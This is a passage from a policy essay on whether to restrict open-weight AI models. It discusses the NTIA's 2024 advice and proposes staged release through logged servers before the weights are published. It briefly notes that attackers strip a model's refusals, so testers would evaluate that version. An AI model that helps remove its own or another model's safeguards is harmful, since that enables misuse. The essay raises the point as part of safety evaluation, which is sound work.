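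L is therefore the main point in dispute. It is high for a model no better than the ones people have already downloaded, and a restriction by one country does little when developers elsewhere publish similar models. It would be much lower for the first open model with Astra's abilities, particularly if the restriction covered every developer capable of building one. These differences make a general ban on open weights hard to justify, but they also mean that the next release may not be as harmless as the last.

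In 2024, the US agency NTIA advised against restricting the open models then available and recommended that the government monitor their risks and be ready to act. That advice fits the formula, although the models NTIA considered were far weaker than those of 2026. It also changes what a regulator has to monitor, because officials can't see individual uses of an open model. They can instead measure its capabilities and look for signs of its use in actual attacks.

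The best time to measure a model's risks is before its weights are released, while the developer still has the only copy. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers, with logs, and publish the weights some months later if little serious misuse had appeared and software makers had repaired the flaws the model could find. The delay would somewhat disadvantage honest users, and a trial with little misuse would be weak evidence of safety if the worst attackers were waiting for the download. Testers would also have to examine the model with its refusals removed, since attackers would use that version.
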